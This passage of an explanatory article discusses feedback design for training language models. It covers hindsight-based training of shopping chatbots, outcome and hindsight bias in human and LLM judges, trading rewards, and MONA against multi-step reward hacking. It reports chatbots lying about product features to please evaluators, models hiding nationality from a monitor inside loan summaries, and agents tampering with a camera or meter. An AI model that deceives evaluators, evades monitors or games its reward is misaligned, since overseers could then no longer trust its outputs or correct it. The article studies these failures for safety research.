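A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world model. As evaluator, it compared conversations with two stores' chatbots and chose the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons per task and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with PPO in some runs and DPO in others.

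They measured the *true utility* of the customer's choice separately from the ratings:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If B turns out not to have 8K, the customer scores 1 for buying C, 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 for buying A, and −1 for buying B.

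The main experiments used *partial hindsight*, in which the customer finds out only about the product he bought. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
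| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, since no other result scores below zero. Those customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight, the average was much higher, at 0.18, but still far below the maximum of 1.

Immediate feedback did significantly more harm with PPO than with DPO, possibly because PPO keeps generating new answers in search of a higher reward, which gives it more chances to find claims that please the evaluator. In the restaurant and course tasks, which used Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

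### Did it help real customers?

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and read replies that the models had written in advance. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and a return counted as regret.

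| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Liang and colleagues found that the first rating was correlated with true utility among the second chatbot's users, but they found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

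The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and participants shopped for an assigned requirement instead of their own. But it shows that the training helped both people and the simulated customers. In a separate check, also on ten scenarios, the simulated evaluator always preferred the same store as the majority of 30 human participants.

The effects extended beyond shopping to tasks the model had not trained on, where training on immediate feedback lowered its scores and training with hindsight raised them. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On question-answering in HaluEval, another hallucination test, the scores were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58.

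With partial hindsight, an evaluator can miss options that the chatbot left out. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and confirmed that the racks were adjustable. The purchase's utility was still fairly high, at 770 / 950 = 0.81, and the customer had no way to discover the cheaper model. In *oracle hindsight*, the evaluator learns about all the options, which would expose the omission.

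All these results come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. A more capable model might deceive customers less to begin with, or find subtler ways to please an evaluator, so the benefit may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### Why can an inaccurate simulation help?

A chatbot's claims influence what the customer buys, but they can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues keep the simulated facts independent of these claims by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt when it generates the facts. The simulated facts may still be wrong, but the chatbot's claims can't bias them in its favour.

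Suppose no available television has 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and the result is worth 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer buys it. Under immediate feedback, the claim earns full marks. Under hindsight, suppose the world model wrongly reports that the television has 8K in a fraction e of cases, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1. The false claim then earns

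e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

on average. With an error rate of 20% this is −0.6, and lying pays only if the simulation is wrong more than half the time.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulation by using the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model as the world model. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model was the world model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

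Independence has limits, though. If the world model always wrongly assumes that one brand has 8K, the chatbot can learn to exploit that mistake by recommending the brand, without deceiving anyone. The reward would then be misspecified, and simulating more results with the same world model would not correct it.

### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to an ideal. Their theorem concerns a customer who continues to receive rewards for many steps after the conversation, with each step counting for γ times as much as the one before. An evaluator who sees only the first N steps misses the rest. When the evaluator compares two such sequences, the error in the difference between their values is at most

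γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 10, and the bound is:

| Steps of hindsight | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 3.14 |
| 20 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 0.05 |

The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes random errors but is more likely to prefer the better sequence when the difference is large. In the standard formula, with its sensitivity parameter set to 1, an evaluator who sees everything has a 73% chance of preferring a sequence that is better by 1 point. After 10 steps of hindsight, the bound puts that chance between 11% and 98%. After 50 steps, the range narrows to between 72% and 74%.

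This result covers only how far ahead the evaluator can see. It compares an evaluator who sees part of a sequence with one who sees all of it, and if the sequence ended well by luck, both will overrate the decision. It also assumes that the evaluator's choice depends only on the rewards, which rules out biased judgement. It has little relevance to the shopping results, where one fact determines whether the purchase was suitable and seeing further ahead adds almost nothing.

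### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

Psychologists call the tendency to judge a decision by its result *outcome bias*. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions in 15 cases that differed only in who made the decision and how it turned out. The students gave higher ratings to decisions that had succeeded.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of part of the experiment with 692 people. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to those who survive, the operation gives him 13.8 more years on average (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 without it, so it looks like a sensible choice.

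Half of the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large. The corresponding differences in the original study were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare because each student in that study rated both versions, and some remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

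Most participants in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account, so part of the effect may be deliberate rather than a mistake. But even the 44 who said they shouldn't rated successful decisions higher, at 1.71 on average compared with 0.96 for failed ones. The experiment used only one scenario. Every participant also knew the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

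*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that the war had ended in different ways, and each group rated the ending it had heard as more probable than did people who had heard no ending. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

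The two biases can occur separately. Participants in Aiyer and colleagues' study knew that the risk of death was 8%, so they could blame the decision without misjudging the odds. Looking back on an event also doesn't always involve hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording in news articles that can bias readers, counts a passage as hindsight bias only if it presents the outcome as having been obvious, so a passage that describes how analysts disagreed beforehand and then reports who was right doesn't count.

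### Do language models judge in the same way?

Many training systems use language models as evaluators, so it matters whether those models share these biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on how knowing the outcome affects judgements of legal responsibility. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the effects were much larger in language models than in people.

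*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes a more careful way to measure hindsight bias. A model reads about a situation and gives the probability of an outcome. In a separate session, it learns that the outcome happened and estimates the probability it would have given from the situation alone. If the first answer is 40% and the second is 55%, the hindsight shift is 15 points. Jhang does this for two different outcomes of each situation and averages the shifts. This design separates the reconstructed forecast from the model's current probability that the event happened, which should be close to 100% once it has learned the result.

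Jhang mainly studied whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces hindsight and other biases. Of 45 preregistered tests on recent models, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. With the five-estimate format, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became less certain of an outcome it had just been told about.

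Model judges can also overlook bad reasoning when the result is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among judges' biases as "fallacy oversight". For example, a judge might accept the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits.

Nakayashiki's experiment comes closest to testing outcome bias in current models. It covers 11 models and 256 invented tasks, each with two tools of known reliability. In the main condition, a scripted agent chose the more reliable tool, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model received the lesson, the result of the run and the full record of both tools, then chose a tool for the next run.

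The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson from the chance failure, but only 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced it, although they had the same record and knew about the same failure in both cases. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect.

The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. The effect was also much stronger when the record didn't include a statement that failures were independent (18.1 points, against 4.2 when it did). Without that statement, it might be reasonable to infer from a failure that the tool had developed a fault.

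Some of the effect may come from careless advice rather than blame. In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints in full, the writer recommended switching tools after an error during a run, and the later session applied that advice to its first choice in a new run. The experiment also tested written lessons, not grades used in training. Still, it shows that a current model can turn one unlucky result into advice against a good decision, even when it has the evidence.

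### When does a biased rating bias training?

Outcome-biased ratings can still favour better decisions. Suppose an evaluator rates every successful decision 1.1 points higher than every failed one, whatever the decision was. If success is all that matters, decisions that succeed more often still get higher average ratings. The rating then works like using the realised outcome as the reward, which is noisy but unbiased.

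Feedback given after the outcome is known causes bias if the penalty for failure depends on what the model did. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, failure lowered the physician's rating by 1.36 points and the patient's by 0.86. Suppose evaluators rated a medical adviser in the same way, with a rating after failure of 0.45 if the adviser made the decision and 0.90 if it left the decision to the patient. If the operation succeeds 60% of the time in both cases, the adviser's average rating is 0.45 + 0.6 × 1.36 = 1.27 for making the decision and 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.86 = 1.42 for leaving it to the patient. Training would teach the adviser to leave risky decisions to patients, with no benefit to them.

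The effect of hindsight bias depends on how training uses the rating. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 0.7, and hindsight moves an evaluator's estimate of what was foreseeable halfway towards the result. He then thinks the right forecast was 0.85 if the event happened and 0.35 if it did not. If he grades forecasts by their squared distance from that figure, the forecast with the best expected grade is the probability-weighted average of the two figures, 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7, which is correct. But if he only picks the better of two forecasts, his choices encourage overconfidence, just as ranking pairs of forecasts by the result does.

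### Advice whose result depends on chance

The evidence for and against hindsight comes from different kinds of decision. In Liang and colleagues' tasks, most of the relevant facts were fixed before the conversation began and were available to the chatbot in its table. Evaluators could use hindsight to correct a false belief about those facts, and doing so rewarded the chatbot little for luck. In the heart operation, nobody could have known the result beforehand. The participants already had the relevant odds, so they learned nothing more from the result about whether the decision was sensible.

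The shopping task involves chance because some features are marked "unspecified". Suppose there is a 60% chance that television B, at $1,010, has 8K. If it does, buying B scores 1 and buying C scores 1,010 / 1,438 = 0.70. If it does not, buying B scores −1 and buying C scores 1. On average, B scores 0.20 and C scores 0.82, so the chatbot should recommend C.

Suppose that one store's chatbot recommends B and another's recommends C, and the evaluator sees a single simulated result. If B has 8K, the first customer got what he wanted for $428 less, so the evaluator prefers the first store. That happens 60% of the time, so training on such comparisons would favour the gamble. This goes wrong even if the evaluator is unbiased, because a comparison records which result was better but not by how much.

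One remedy is to simulate several results for each recommendation and show the evaluator all of them. Over ten simulated results, B has the higher average only if it has 8K in at least nine, which happens about 5% of the time. Real feedback can't be averaged this way, because a real customer buys the television only once. But the world model has to get the odds roughly right. If it gave B a 95% chance of having 8K, more simulations would make evaluators wrongly prefer B more consistently.

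Designers could also use the measured utility as the reward instead of asking which store was better. The average utility is 0.20 for B and 0.82 for C, so training would favour C even with one result per recommendation, provided the updates were linear in the reward. This only works where someone can measure the value of the result, which is much easier for a television than for career advice.

For advice that needs human judgement, designers could collect separate ratings of the decision and the result. One evaluator would see everything the chatbot could see, including the product table, but not what happened next. She could catch a false claim about B without knowing how the advice turned out. Another person would rate how satisfied he was with the result, without grading the advice.

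Asking one evaluator to do both jobs and ignore the result is less reliable. Aiyer and colleagues' participants showed outcome bias even when they rejected it in principle, and warning a model doesn't always help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores influenced model judges, and that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case it tested. In Nakayashiki's experiment, an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another instruction, used after both success and failure, let the model say that nothing needed to change and reduced those choices to 3.1%.

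Designers can run a model judge in a new session that doesn't include the result, but they can't make a person forget it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to other biases. Liang and colleagues didn't test separate ratings or repeated simulations, so it is still unclear how much either would add to RLHS when results depend heavily on chance.

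## Can feedback given at the moment of decision replace the outcome?

An evaluator who grades a decision before anyone knows the result can't reward good luck or punish bad luck. Designers can instead base the grade on an estimate of the decision's expected outcome, a check of the evidence and reasoning behind it, or an overseer's approval in advance. These methods remove some or all of the luck, but they introduce errors that grading by the actual outcome would avoid.

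| Method | Information it uses | Main cost | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated simulation | A model of what could follow the decision | Many simulated runs for each decision | Wrong odds become wrong rewards |
| Learned value function | Results of earlier decisions in similar situations | A large record of results, kept up to date as the policy changes | Old luck becomes a lasting error |
| Check of the reasoning | The evidence, the argument and the decision | A judge that reads every attempt | A weak argument can look sound |
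| Overseer's approval | The overseer's forecast of where a step will lead | Skilled attention at every step | The overseer can miss good plans or approve bad ones |

### Averaging many simulated results

Suppose the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.4, so it is worse than the safe 5. Whenever the program gambles, its designers run a simulator 100 times and use the average payout as the reward.

| Reward for gambling (true p = 0.4) | Average | Standard deviation | How often it beats the safe 5 |
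|---|---|---|---|
| One real payout | 4 | 4.9 | 40% |
| 100 simulations with the right odds | 4 | 0.49 | 2% |
| 100 simulations that use p = 0.6 | 6 | 0.49 | 97% |

Averaging removes nearly all the luck from the reward, whether the odds used are right or wrong. But with the wrong odds, training pushes the program towards the gamble as strongly as it should push the program away. Although real payouts are much noisier, over enough tries they would lead the program to the safe option.

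An error in the simulator does harm here only if it changes which option looks better. A simulator that used a probability of 0.45 would overrate the gamble, at 4.5, but still rank it below the safe option. If the true probability were 0.48, an error of 0.03 would be enough to reverse the ranking. Simulation is therefore least reliable when the options are close in value, although choosing the wrong one then also does less harm.

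The simulated runs also have to vary everything the program didn't know when it made the decision. Suppose a card player bets on a face-down card, and the simulator restarts the game 100 times with the same card in place. All 100 runs give the same result, so their average depends on luck as much as a single payout does. To estimate the expected outcome given what the player knew when betting, the designers have to draw a new card for each run.

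### Learning values from earlier decisions

A *value function* predicts the return from a given situation. Designers can train one on the results of earlier decisions, without building a simulator, and use its prediction as the reward.

A value function pools the luck of many past decisions, but it can also preserve that luck. If it has learned from 25 gambles at p = 0.4, there is about a 15% chance that at least 13 of them won, in which case it will rate the gamble above the safe option. Luck in real payouts varies from one update to the next, but the value function's error stays the same until the designers retrain it, so the program learns from the error as if it were a fact about the gamble.

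The prediction's error becomes a risk when the prediction replaces the real reward. If the prediction were used only as a baseline that doesn't depend on the action, the same error would cancel out.

### A reward built on market returns

Financial trading shows why designers might want steadier feedback than realised outcomes provide. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) describes market feedback as delayed and noisy, and assumes that one program's trades barely move the prices of heavily traded assets. Under that assumption, a trading program can score well by luck but can do little to change the prices that determine its score.

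Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write an investment report and end it with one of five ratings, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The training label comes from what the share price did next. They compute the returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, divide each by its volatility, and combine the results:

signal = 0.3 · z₃ + 0.5 · z₇ + 0.2 · z₁₅

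where z₃, z₇ and z₁₅ are the scaled returns. The top 15% of signals become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the lowest 3% "strong sell". In the last stage of training, the reward depends on how the model's rating compares with this label. The full reward also covers the structure of the report and whether its claims cite sources, which are both things a judge can check at the time.

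The labels record which band a result fell into but not its size. A poor fortnight and a crash can both count as "strong sell", so a model that learns to match labels doesn't necessarily learn to maximise returns. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tune the model on its own answers that got the direction right, and this kind of filtering leaves out cases where the same reasoning failed.

In a three-month test on six shares and funds, the model gained 5.0% on average, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1, the best of the general-purpose models. A version trained only with reinforcement learning gained 1.5%. The test covered only six assets over one summer, so luck could easily have affected the results. The paper also gives two different figures, 1.88 and 2.72, for the model's risk-adjusted return on Nvidia.

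The choice of dates is also a problem. Xiao and colleagues tested the model on June to August 2024 and trained it on data from the other months between January 2024 and May 2025. However, each training input contains news from the previous 30 days, so an input from September 2024 could describe events in August.

### Adding a check of the reasoning

*Process supervision* scores the steps of a model's work instead of only its result. It is common in mathematics, where a judge can tell whether a step is correct. A judge can't do this for most investment arguments, so *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the argument is consistent.

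A search program first finds the passages in the model's input that concern the chosen shares. A language model then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- whether the decision fits the evidence

The average of the three is s. The market reward, r, is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the return of a market index and trading costs. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. The simpler one adds a bonus for sound reasoning, r + 2s. The other, which they prefer, uses s to scale the return:

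- if r is positive, the reward is r · (0.5 + s)
- if r is zero or negative, the reward is r · (2 − s)

When the reasoning is perfect, the formula multiplies a gain by 1.5 and leaves a loss unchanged. When the reasoning is the worst possible, it halves a gain and doubles a loss. Its purpose is to give little reward for a profit with a poor justification.

They argue that this improves the signal-to-noise ratio, because poor reasoning suggests that a profit was lucky. But multiplying a return by 1.5 increases the part due to luck as well as the part due to skill. The argument works only to the extent that s distinguishes skilful trades from lucky ones, and a well-argued trade can still succeed by luck.

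The formula also scales gains and losses differently, so the average scaled reward no longer depends only on the average return. Suppose the designers measure the gamble relative to the safe option, so that it gains or loses 5, and the chance of winning is 0.45. Gambling loses 0.5 on average, but if the program argues for it perfectly, the scaled reward averages 0.45 × 7.5 − 0.55 × 5 = +0.63, so training favours it. The multipliers for gains and losses are equal only at s = 0.75, and when the program's explanation scores higher than that, the formula favours volatile trades. The simpler formula avoids this problem because it leaves r unchanged.

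### What the trading experiments found

Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on news about Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested it on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the returns.

| | Chinese shares: return | Chinese shares: s | US shares: return | US shares: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
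| Untrained | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Trained on returns only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Trained on r + 2s | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Trained on scaled returns | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone made the reasoning much worse. On Chinese shares, the measured rate of invented claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%, while with scaled returns it fell to 0.1%. This is the clearest benefit of the check. However, the training also rewarded s, so a high s is weaker evidence of good reasoning than an independent test would be.

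The effect on profits is much less certain. On Chinese shares, the scaled reward did no better than returns alone. On US shares it did 2.7 points better, but that is smaller than the spread between its own runs, and the untrained model beat all three trained ones. None of the trained models matched the market index's return relative to volatility in either country. The model trained on scaled returns also had the largest fall from a peak on Chinese shares, 12.0% compared with 9.8% for the untrained model. This is consistent with the formula rewarding volatility, but the model trained on r + 2s had a nearly identical fall, so there must be some other cause as well.

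When Sun and colleagues simply multiplied r by s, the model could reduce the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly, and it apparently learned to do so. Its reasoning score averaged 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones. With their preferred formula, the score on losing trades was 0.97.

In the other experiment, the judge read the whole input, about 30,000 tokens, instead of the roughly 10,000 it normally read after the search. The trained model's return on Chinese shares fell to 26.5%, below that of the untrained model, and its reasoning score fell to 0.81. A judge can evidently do worse with all the evidence than with a good selection of it.

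The judge isn't shown the return, but its training data may include information about the period, which could lead it to favor arguments for shares that later rose. Sun and colleagues don't report its knowledge cutoff or exact instructions. Even if the judge has no information about later events, the final reward isn't decision-time feedback, because the return determines both the reward's sign and how s affects it.

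Both trading projects also used GRPO and divided each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Sun and colleagues say that normalising within the group removes the market's general trend, but subtracting the mean already does most of that. Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a portfolio that usually gains a little and occasionally loses heavily look better than it is.

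### When the model can change its own score

A small trader has to take the market as it comes. Other programs can influence the measurements that will later determine their reward.

Suppose that, before gambling at p = 0.6, the program chooses which of two meters will record the payout. One is accurate, and the other always records 10. The recorded payout averages 6 with the accurate meter and 10 with the faulty one. Luck averages out, so the training updates are statistically unbiased, but they still favor the faulty meter because its recorded payout is higher. A more accurate estimate of the recorded payout only makes the program more certain to choose that meter.

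Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for this kind of problem. They call it *multi-step reward hacking* when a model gets a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, with no single step being enough. For example, choosing the faulty meter gains the program nothing until it also gambles.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

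r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. "Myopic" refers to the training, which ignores later rewards, and "non-myopic" refers to the overseer, who looks ahead. In the example, choosing a meter has no immediate reward. Unless the overseer sees some reason to prefer the faulty one, training has no reason to favour it.

The MONA paper proves that a model trained with MONA, when choosing an action, has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. The proof traces the causal effects of the action. A model has an incentive to control something only if its action can affect the objective through that thing, and under MONA the objective includes nothing from later steps.

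The overseer's approval has to account for all the later consequences of an action, because myopic training ignores them. For example, the robot can look through the window for the parcel before it opens a door. Without approval, looking earns −1 point and opening a door at random earns 5, so a myopically trained robot never looks. If the overseer knows that looking leads to a certain 10 points, she gives it an approval of 10. Looking is then worth −1 + 10 = 9, and the robot learns to do it.

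### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in tasks of only two steps. Both methods received the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the programming task, the model first writes ten tests and then a program that has to pass them. A judge scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. Ordinary training led to a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. MONA produced better programs despite a lower measured reward. The graphs show ten runs of each method.

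In the second task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Over five runs, ordinary training produced scores higher than the model could have reached without using nationality, even though the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries encoded nationality in a form the monitor didn't detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained models performed much worse, while the MONA models' performance did not change. MONA's score was about the best possible without nationality.

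In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, but the results were much the same. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows the effect that credit from later steps can have, but it is weaker evidence about how models respond to pressure from a monitor.

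The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which a program should push one box into a hole. It can earn more by interfering with the camera that monitors the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the results for neural networks trained with PPO, taken from data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted strategy | 91.5% | 0.0% |
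| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm what the original experiment found, but they do not come from an independent repetition of the training. The approval in this comparison was ideal, because the researchers computed it from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval in a simpler version of the experiment, the program often had to look several steps ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, looking ahead some number of steps still gave good results without the unwanted strategy.

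A fourth experiment, in which two models competed in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the models to cooperate against the intent of the rules, but the models settled on normal bidding under both training methods.

The step-level scores in all three settings are a form of process supervision. Ordinary training also used these scores, but they did not prevent the unwanted strategies, because a model that also gets credit for later rewards learns to take steps that both look good and lead to a high reward later. Removing the credit for later rewards did prevent them.

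### Simulation can bring the incentive back

An overseer who is unsure where a step will lead might simulate the rest of the task. This undid MONA's benefit in the loan task, although it would be an excellent way to remove luck for a gamble with fixed odds.

Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the simulated result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality to the copy. Training no longer rewarded it for helping its own later steps, but now rewarded it in the same way for helping the copy.

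They rank ways of building approval by how much it depends on what would actually happen. In the safest, the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step, which limits the model to steps she could use. In the version they expect to be most useful, she predicts how valuable the step will be if the model continues, without seeing what it does next. The ranking continues with forecasts by a prediction market, then simulations in which the overseer finishes the task, then simulations in which the model does. In the last method, the overseer watches the real result and computes the same credit as ordinary training, so it has no advantage over ordinary training.

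Even a prediction market, which uses no facts from after the decision, can be unsafe. Traders might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality and forecast a high score for that reason. Their forecast would be accurate, and an overseer who relied on it would reward the strategy without understanding it. An accurate estimate of the expected score therefore removes luck from the reward but not the incentive to steer it.

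### What approval costs

An overseer can approve a plan only if she sees why it would work. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have found it. The robot in the parcel example can miss a useful move for the same reason. If the overseer thinks the window is useless, she might value the robot's prospects at 5 after it has looked. Looking is then worth 4 and opening a door at once is worth 5, so the robot never looks.

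MONA can do more than copy people, however. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained model earns at least as much as an expert if the approval equals the return that the expert would earn from the next state onward. In every state, the model can choose the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The proof assumes exact values and perfect training. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking.

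A compromise is to give credit for a few later steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon improved performance but eventually brought back the unwanted strategy. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, however. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

Models can also learn to deceive the overseer. According to the theorem, the model has an incentive to control its approval, and it can do that in a single step by making a persuasive false claim. MONA doesn't address this *single-step reward hacking*. Letting the model explain an action before the overseer judges it can help her understand the action, but it also gives the model more opportunity to persuade her. A shopping assistant that wins approval by inventing a television's features would be just as successful under MONA. Showing evaluators a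 simulated purchase is the better remedy for this kind of deception. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that remedy but prefer to improve the overseer, because for more capable systems they worry more about models that steer the results evaluators see.

Shorter steps make each judgment easier but require more judgments. The designers have to choose steps short enough that the overseer can evaluate each one and no single step could do unacceptable harm. For a capable model, such steps might be very short. MONA also removes only the incentive that this stage of training creates, so a model could still pursue a long undesired plan because of something it learned elsewhere.

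### Overseers who learn from results

An overseer would normally want to know how her earlier decisions turned out. In the example with two meters, suppose she has no preference between them until she reads that runs with the first averaged a reward of 6 and runs with the second averaged 10. If she doesn't know that the second meter is faulty, she may reasonably start to approve of using it. No update gives the model credit for a later reward, but past rewards have influenced her approval, so over several rounds the model learns the strategy that MONA was supposed to prevent.

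Heath ran a preliminary test of approval that a program learns from examples. In his version of Camera Dropbox, one simple statistical model estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, another does the same for the unwanted strategy, and the difference is the reward. The best run showed no unwanted behaviour but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval.

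This result is weak evidence of safety, because a program that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could have produced either the intended behaviour or the unwanted one. He did not test the language-model tasks.

An overseer who never learns any results, on the other hand, can't correct her mistakes about which strategies work. If she believes the gamble wins 60% of the time when it actually wins 40%, she will keep approving it. One solution is to tell her the results only along with an independent check of how they came about, such as an inspection of the meter. She could then change what she approves when she understands why a strategy worked, rather than whenever it scored well.

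### When the real outcome is the better signal

Realised outcomes are hard to improve on as feedback when a program makes many similar decisions and the outcomes are measured accurately, in a way the program can't influence. Nobody then needs to know the odds or understand the strategy. Forecasting the news usually meets these conditions, and so does a board game, where the rules define winning exactly. AlphaGo could learn from results that no expert would have predicted because every recorded win was a real one.

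Decision-time feedback is more attractive when decisions are rare, when a single bad result is unacceptable, or when the program can tamper with the measurement of outcomes. It is also useful when good evidence about the odds already exists. A doctor who knows the recovery rates of two treatments learns very little from one more patient's outcome.

Designers can reward the program with simulated averages and use real payouts only to check the simulator. If the simulator assumes a payout rate of 0.6 and the true rate is 0.4, about 25 real gambles are enough to put the observed rate two standard errors from the simulator's figure. If the rates are 0.52 and 0.48, the check takes about 625. This method is safe when the program can't affect the gamble's payout. If the program also chooses the meter that records the payouts, the records could make a wrong simulator look accurate, and the designers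 would have to measure the results in a way the program can't influence.
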